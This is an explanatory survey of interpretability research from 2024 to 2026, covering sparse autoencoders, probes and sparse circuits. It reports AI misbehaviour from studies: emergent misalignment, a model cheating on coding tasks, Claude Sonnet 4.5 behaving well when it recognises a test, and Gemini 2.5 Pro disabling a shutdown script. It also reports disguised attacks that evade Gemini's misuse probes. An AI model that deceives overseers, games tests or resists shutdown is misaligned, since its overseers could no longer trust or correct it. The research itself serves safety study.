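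Large autoencoders often have many dead latents, which no longer respond to anything. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not been active in 10 million tokens. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an Anthropic autoencoder were alive, and up to 90% died in some of OpenAI's own tests without countermeasures. To reduce this, the OpenAI team set the encoder's initial weights to match the decoder's and added a task that trained dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones. With these changes, only 7% of the latents in its 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead.

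The team also measured how the error changes with the number of latents n and the number active at once, k. The error is relative to always guessing the average activation, which would score 1. For GPT-4, they fitted the formula

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k = 32, this fit gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,000 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million. About 0.20 of each figure comes from the second term, which does not depend on n, so adding latents would never remove it if the fit holds. Gao and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's activations may contain unstructured noise, or some structure other than a sum of a few directions. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

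A small error in the reconstruction can still remove information that GPT-4 uses. The team therefore replaced the real activations with the reconstruction and ran the rest of GPT-4 on it. The predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation.

The usual measure made the same result look much better. It compares how much the loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the residual stream activations with how much it rises when they are all set to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's loss is normally 2.0, but is 2.2 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. The reconstruction raises the loss by 2% as much as the zeros do, so it scores 98%. OpenAI's autoencoder scored 98.2%. Setting the activations to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction can score well.

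Gao and colleagues used further tests to judge the latents themselves, mostly on autoencoders for GPT-2 Small:

- They collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and checked how well the best single latent did on each. This assumes that researchers can guess which features a model should have.
- They looked for patterns of tokens that would predict when a latent was active. OpenAI's 2023 score for explanations could be too generous here. One feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" scored highly. The new test therefore also counted false predictions.
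- They removed one latent at a time and measured how many of the model's next-token logits changed. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the logits, compared with about 60% for a single entry of the residual stream.

Larger autoencoders generally did better on these tests. But many randomly chosen activations of the GPT-4 latents still did not fit a single meaning. The team had also used passages of only 64 tokens, which may have been too short to reveal GPT-4's more interesting behaviour.

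### Gemma Scope

OpenAI published its code and its autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, but for GPT-4 it released only a viewer. Outside researchers could look at the GPT-4 latents but not experiment with them, and few could afford to train a comparable set for another modern model. In August 2024, DeepMind tried to fill this gap with JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2, Google's openly available family of models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer and sub-layer of the versions with about 2 and 9 billion weights, and selected layers of the version with about 27 billion. Its largest autoencoders have about a million latents.

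The release fitted the two main goals that Google DeepMind's team had named in an earlier progress update, which were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic properties. Gemma Scope also made independent tests easier, because researchers could now compare autoencoders with other methods on the same model.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported their own test of whether autoencoders help to detect harmful requests, including ones unlike those in the training data. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every entry of the activation vector and may therefore learn accidental patterns.

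The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used different collections, jailbreaks and disguises from those in training. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014, and the final test 3,850. The probes read activations after layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

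The team scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single-latent probes could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

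The team suspected that Gemma Scope's autoencoders had been trained on too few of the model's own chat responses. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the real activations. With the original Gemma Scope autoencoder, AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar requests. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered most to the probe on unfamiliar requests.

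The latents did help the team find a fault in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar differences, which also helped the linear probe they were comparing with the latents. Without the correction, the probe might have relied on question marks and failed on unfamiliar requests, so the comparison understates the practical value of the latents.

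Smith and colleagues could not tell why the autoencoders did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The team called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to change their plans. But other groups had also failed to beat simpler methods when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer them, so the team gave lower priority to basic research on autoencoders. They speculated that the field had invested too much in it, but they did not call the method useless.

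### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 113 classification tasks, so its results depend less on the choice of any one task. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to checking whether one sentence follows from another. The team used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

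Trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test result would have given the autoencoders an unfair advantage. The team therefore imagined a practitioner who trains several kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then runs it on the test data. The practitioner chose first among five ordinary methods, then among the same five plus probes on autoencoder latents. When latent probes were available, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly.

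The team then made the tasks harder in ways they expected to favour latents. They used as few as two training examples, made one class rare, or mislabelled some examples. On average, the latents gave no advantage in any of these conditions. Across eight datasets that differed from the training data, the latents often did worse than ordinary probes. A latent that responded to the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on its French translation. It was not active on the French phrase at all, so its apparent meaning held only in English.

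Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for probes on latents. Its method used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried Anthropic's method on 60 of their datasets, the share on which probes on latents did better than ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

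The latents also revealed errors in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent responded to ungrammatical text, including many sentences that the collection labelled as grammatical. When the team asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, their majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. An ordinary probe found many of the same mistakes, but the latent agreed with the majority more often on the disputed sentences, perhaps because it had not learned from the faulty labels.

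*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that results favouring autoencoders repeatedly misled the two lead researchers until they found a stronger method to compare with. They still found it considerably easier to spot problems in a dataset with latents, because Neuronpedia, a public website, already has descriptions of them.

### Similar scores for random networks

Unlike these tests of usefulness, automated scores measure how well people or models can explain a latent. The scores seemed more encouraging, but a high score does not show that the model learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps in 2018. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights,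 and on copies of these models with random weights. As a further control, they ran the trained models on random vectors in place of tokens, choosing a new vector each time a token appeared.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per autoencoder. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks matched the latent's activity. In many cases, the latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Random vectors, used as a control, scored close to guessing. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models.

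A random network can produce explainable latents because it still gives the same word much the same vector each time. A latent that responds only to the word "river" is easy to explain, but an autoencoder can find one in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models this spread increased in later layers, as it should if the latents there represent more abstract features. In random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The result is stronger evidence against the scores than against the autoencoders, which may have described the random networks correctly. Earlier work had found that autoencoders recover much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

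An average score can also mislead because it counts every latent equally, however often it is active. If an autoencoder has 99 readable latents, each active on 0.1% of tokens, and one unreadable latent active on half of them, then 99% of its latents are readable, but they account for only about 17% of the times a latent is active. DeepMind's team recommended weighting the scores by how often each latent is active. They also removed most of the very frequently active latents by changing the training penalty. A commenter on their post objected that such latents might represent something real in the model, in which case splitting them up could improve the score while making the description less accurate. The team agreed that this was plausible.

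### What defenders replied

Sam Marks, a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that DeepMind's probing test was not a fair test of autoencoders. He wrote that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a probe generalise. The experiment tested whether classifiers that use only a few understandable concepts generalise better, and he thought there had never been a strong reason to expect they would. Kantamneni and colleagues had listed a similar limitation of their own study.

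Another commenter added that the comparison favours the linear probe, because researchers train it on labelled examples of the target concept, while the autoencoder learns without labels and loses some information. The model may also represent harmful intent slightly differently from how the dataset defines it. A latent that matched the model's representation would then score lower than the probe, although it would describe the model better. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict what the model will do, such as refusing a request.

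A member of DeepMind's team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so failing at it still counts against the method. They would have accepted slightly worse results than the linear probe's, but took the large gap as a sign that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. This argument is convincing for anyone choosing a tool to monitor a model, but it does not show which concepts the model uses.

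Marks proposed a different kind of task, in which nobody has labelled data for the unwanted concept. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, he and his colleagues started with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They read the descriptions of its latents and removed those related to gender, without using examples labelled by gender. A simple method later did well on the same task by deleting words such as "she" from the text. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintained that autoencoders could help where no such shortcut exists.

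By the end of the exchange, the two sides had moved closer together. One of the DeepMind researchers now compared autoencoders to clustering, which sorts data into groups that need not be the true ones. Marks wrote that he had always used autoencoders this way, but that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts did have reason to change their minds.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the uses that remain

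In December 2025, nine months after lowering the priority of this research, DeepMind released a larger collection, *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers every layer and sub-layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) said they were responding to a surge of studies that used autoencoders to trace how a model carries out a task in several steps. The collection therefore also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input through a few active latents, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds its own input. Some transcoders span several layers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the autoencoders also use Matryoshka training, which trains smaller subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. Smith and colleagues had earlier cited this method as progress on feature absorption, in which a general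 latent stays inactive on some examples it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that researchers would use the tools to debug unexpected behaviour, audit AI agents, and develop defences against jailbreaks and false statements. Autoencoders suit such work better than they suit detecting a known concept, because a researcher searching for an unknown problem in a model has no labels for training a probe. OpenAI found its 2025 "persona" features through this kind of search.

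Researchers continued to question the evaluations in 2026, in works such as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines whether autoencoders beat random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible. If two equally good autoencoders for the same layer contain different features, neither set can be the definitive list of what the model represents. A researcher looking for the cause of a fault can still use either autoencoder, as long as an experiment on the model confirms the result.

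## From explaining models to finding and fixing faults, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to investigate a fault that had surprised researchers. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o by training the finished model further on a small set of examples of insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

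### Bad advice on one subject

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how widely this happens. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each area. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 questions on other matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model judged what share of the replies showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

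Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the sets of correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a request for ten quick ways to get money. The original GPT-4o began with freelance work, while the copy trained on bad advice about cars began with robbing a bank, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers made the model slightly more misaligned than obviously wrong ones did.

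The team also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this kind of training, the model receives only a score for each answer. When wrong answers received higher scores, o3-mini became misaligned too. A score carries much less information than a complete example, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training was strengthening something already present in the model. Consistent with this, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

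### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To find out what the training had strengthened, the team compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model (the version that exists before OpenAI turns it into a chatbot), and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and record each latent's average activation.
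2. Rank the latents by how much their activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations and check whether its answers become misaligned. Subtract the direction from the fine-tuned models and check whether they improve.
4. Read the texts that most activate the latents with the strongest effects.

Strong steering can turn a model's output into nonsense, so the team kept it weak enough that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. Of the ten latents that stood out, latent 10 had the largest effect. It responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal joking about an air raid. In chat data, it responded to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately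 bad advice.

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comic villain. Subtracting it removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but removed only part of it from the model trained on bad legal advice. The rise in this latent's activation alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues proposed that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Strengthening a toxic character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the error on the fine-tuning examples, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely to appear.

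The subtraction experiment is better evidence for this account than the addition experiment, because adding a direction for villainous speech might make any model talk like a villain, regardless of its fine-tuning. But the toxic persona is only part of the explanation, since no single latent reproduced the behaviour of the fine-tuned models. Steering with latent 10 led to more recommendations of illegal acts without more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did increase the errors.

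Other groups found similar features. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes work on Llama and Qwen that a group in Anthropic's fellowship programme began before learning of OpenAI's. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered four openly available models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for the texts most closely linked to the features that caused the misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the objection that such a feature merely reflects misalignment that has already occurred. The researchers extracted the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compared them with random directions as a control.

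### Early warning and repair

The toxic persona latent could reveal a problem that the test questions missed. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code was enough to produce misaligned answers. The latent was already clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 test questions but had become more deceptive in other tests.

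This search was easier than most audits would be, because the team knew what misbehaviour to look for, could provoke it easily, and had copies of the model from just before and after a short training run. When they compared activations on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked among the top 100. An auditor could have found them by reading what each of the 100 responded to, but would still have needed a test of misbehaviour to confirm that they mattered.

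Repairing the model took very little data. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment from well over 10% to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The autoencoder helped explain the fault, but this repair did not depend on it.

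In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents that had become less active. The latent with the largest drop normally responds most strongly to the marker that opens each chatbot reply and to explanatory text on the web. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Suppressing such latents in the original model did much less to cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice thus seems both to strengthen a harmful character and to weaken the usual helpful one, but only strengthening the harmful character readily produces misbehaviour by itself.

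### Attributing a bad answer to latents

Comparing two models has a weakness as a way to find causes, because the latent that changes most need not be the one that produces the bad behaviour. It also requires a second, well-behaved model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared good and bad answers from the same model instead. For each latent and each token of the prompt, they calculated

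δ = −(g · *d*) × ((a − ā) · *d*)

Here *d* is the latent's direction, *a* is the activation vector, *ā* is its average over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on a given answer. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable. Like attribution patching, the formula estimates the effect of a change, in this case how much the loss would rise if the activation along *d* returned to its average.

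Suppose a · *d* is 3 and ā · *d* is 1. For a bad answer, g · *d* is −0.2, so δ is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the direction makes that answer more likely. For a good answer to the same prompt, g · *d* is 0.1, so δ is −0.2. The difference, 0.6, measures how strongly the direction favours the bad answer over the good one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged such differences over many tokens and pairs of answers, then checked the estimates by steering with the 100 highest-ranked latents.

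They used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, attribution found more latents that could produce or suppress the behaviour than ranking by the change in activation did. The same latent ranked first for both models. It responded to emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The team called it the "provocative" feature and could not explain why two such different faults shared it.

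Like plain saliency maps, the estimate can miss a cause where the gradient is close to zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention Integrated Gradients as a possible fix. Their formula also ignores the autoencoder's encoder, so a direction can receive credit on a token where its latent is inactive. Steering reduces both risks for latents in the top 100, but it cannot recover a latent that the estimate wrongly left out.

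### Training a model with almost no weights

These methods find directions that affect a model's behaviour without explaining how the weights compute them. A different team at OpenAI tried to make the weights themselves readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily mix unrelated features.

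The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other units, that could still do the task with all the other units fixed at their average activations. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. Removing only a circuit's units from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

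One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 units and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's as its value, to copy the type of mark.

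As an invented example, suppose the text has five tokens, including the opening mark. The head's matching score is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for each of the other four tokens, so the mark receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or 97%, of the attention. Its value is 1 if it is a double mark and −1 if it is a single mark, so the head outputs 0.97 or −0.97. The positive output raises the logit of a double mark, and the negative output favours a single mark.

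A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head attends equally to every token, which averages a signal that is active at opening brackets. A later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should sometimes leave out a closing bracket. If two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.15, the model correctly closes both lists. With 20 tokens the average is 0.1, so it should close only one.

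The complete model, including the parts outside the circuit, did make this mistake on long lists. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. This is some of the strongest evidence in the paper because the researchers predicted the errors from the circuit and then produced them, even in dense models.

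The three circuits that the team studied by hand took about a day each, compared with months for the curve detectors, but the team chose them because they looked simple. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections in total, while those of the bracket circuit have 283, and the team doubted that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without examples of the task. Some units in the quotation circuit also responded to other things elsewhere in the training data. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later tested single weights in one of these models and in others. It found that many of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

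Making the models readable greatly reduced their capability. For a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights did better on both measures, but the team could not keep models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability. Gao and colleagues concluded that they could not train a leading model this way.

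They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with "bridges", small networks that translate the activations of one into those of the other before every attention and MLP layer. They also trained for the dense model's predictions to stay nearly the same when translated activations replaced its own. They then changed the quotation-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. The effect was smaller in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

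The bridge experiments show that the dense model has a direction that controls the choice of quotation mark, but not that it calculates the choice with the same circuit as the sparse model, since different circuits can produce signals that the bridge translates equally well.

By then, Anthropic had found another way to study circuits, which worked on large models. Its 2025 method, circuit tracing, replaces the MLPs of an existing model with transcoders that span several layers, then uses attribution to draw a graph of how their latents influence one another on a given prompt. Anthropic applied it to various behaviours in its publicly released models. Gao and colleagues point out that the graphs do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The weights between latents are also too noisy to read directly, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt. In their view, a circuit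 found this way may partly reflect the replacement network instead of the original model. Sparse training avoids that problem, but researchers who use it give up studying the large models that people use.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to explain a network completely. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda had already described interpretability as one safety method among several. His team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and he presented it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025).

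The team had several reasons to doubt that anyone would soon reverse-engineer a large model. Autoencoders still left errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and when one component was removed, others still compensated. Models now also reasoned in long chains and used outside tools, so studying a single run through the layers explained less of their behavior. The team thought an additional researcher would probably achieve more by other means, though it did not claim that full understanding was impossible.

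They advise researchers to start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and then choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop a new method only if those fail. A project without a proxy task should get a fixed period of exploration, ideally two weeks, and then has to produce a prediction that an experiment can test.

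Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on its safety tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

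Steering can cause misbehaviour as well as uncover it, so this result calls for some caution. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the forms of misbehaviour studied. The figure of 8% therefore depends on which direction the researchers subtract. The DeepMind post says that a core difficulty of such work is verifying that a change in behaviour is not a side effect of the steering.

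In another case, the DeepMind team did not need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team also read records of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning and found some awareness of being tested, along with outbursts of apparent frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". Google included some of the findings in that model's safety report.

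### Probes that monitor Gemini

DeepMind also used probes, one of the oldest methods in the field, to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A second language model can do this job, but it has to read every request again, which can double the cost. A probe avoids this second reading because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed.

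Existing probes failed on long requests. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose each token in a ten-token harmful passage scores 5, and every other token in the 900,000-token prompt scores −1. The average is −0.9999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. The team's preferred probe instead takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and reports the highest result, which here is 5. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms, though, because a long harmless prompt has many windows that could score high.

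The team trained most of the probes only on short requests, since training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They chose each probe's threshold on separate data and weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. These are some of the results:

| Monitor | Long harmless requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
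| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Preferred probe | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe with averaging | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe with a simple maximum | 43.97% | 0% | 3.94% | 21.93% |

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their results Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The best system combined the two, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Flash. One such combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the ranking of the best systems remains uncertain.

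Google used these findings when it deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. The probes do not stop a determined attacker. The preferred probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, while Flash missed a fifth of them. A probe also does not explain what the model does with a request. But the engineers needed only a reliable signal, and ordinary probes had already done better than autoencoders at providing one in DeepMind's earlier comparison.

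### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. He wrote that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really going on, and that the field had been finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including those in his own sparse models. The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrate his first point, because the rise to 8% could be hidden misbehaviour or a side effect, and knowing how the model recognises a test would help to determine which.

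One reader of the post, in *a comment on it*, doubted that full understanding is possible, because a model absorbs more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. Gao could reply that a person needs only to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But even that may not be possible, since Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

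Critics of the pragmatic programme worried that it would crowd out other research. In *the discussion of DeepMind's post*, one critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another participant answered that most progress comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more narrowly that studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and that if researchers judge the results only against easier methods that don't look inside the model, the work that survives will be whatever performs better, whether or not it explains anything.

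Lindsey's team at Anthropic takes an approach between the two positions. They explore a model's odd behaviour with whatever tools are available, and use an objective task mostly at the end, to check their findings. DeepMind's researchers agree in their post that this has worked well, but attribute it partly to good judgement and to early access to new models, which few other researchers have.

DeepMind's team also accepts that a proxy task can test how well researchers understand a model, for example by having them use an explanation to predict which inputs will make it fail. The explanation of the bracket circuit passed such a test. The team would still give that result limited weight, because they regard tiny language models as too different from leading ones for such results to transfer reliably. Gao and colleagues hope large models contain the same kinds of circuit, and propose training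 sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to find out which kinds to look for.

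## The cat-and-car neuron examined again, October 2026

By 2026 many researchers had given up on single neurons, partly because of one neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread it. Cammarata had worked at OpenAI on the curve detectors and on the automated explanations of GPT-2's neurons. He had since moved to Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and published the essay. Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). The company stands to gain if people believe networks can be understood, so checks by outsiders matter more than usual.

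### What unit 55 responds to

The neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e. *Feature Visualization* showed in 2017 that it responds to a mixture of cats, foxes and cars. In 2020 *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, used it as evidence that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. The example then reached general readers through blog posts such as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

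For the new essay, Cammarata looked again at the images that activate the unit and asked what single feature they might share. His answer was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) repeats his remark to MIT Technology Review that he saw it in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the network. The unit also responds to V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes lower its activation. It does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

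The pool table and the dobermann are better evidence than the cats and cars, because the "V shape" explanation predicts both results and the "cats and cars" explanation predicts neither. But *Zoom In* had already considered a shared feature for this unit in 2020. It rejected the idea because the unit's feature visualizations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, and detecting only a V would not explain details such as whiskers.

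Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. It now says that the unit does detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature underlying both. This is a weaker claim than that the unit is simply a V detector. A test would have to vary the shape and the object separately, as in this table of invented activations:

| Image | Only the V matters | Only cats and cars matter | Both matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
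| Cat's face with a pointed outline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cat's face with a rounded outline | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Corner of a pool table | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Snail's shell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pool table rules out the middle column, and the whiskers count against the first. The revised essay fits the last column best. Testing the neuron with drawings of V shapes at many angles and sizes, like the artificial curves used in 2020, would show how much of the neuron's response the shape accounts for.

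Besides unit 55, *Zoom In* cited a car detector in an earlier layer as evidence for superposition, because it had strong connections to many neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Cammarata disputes this evidence too, reporting that InceptionV1 contains more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If he is right, the car detector was passing on information about the car's pose, and the "dog neurons" did not detect only dogs.

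### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls his general explanation recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends its response from one case to a related case, and from there to another. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would think the combination was arbitrary.

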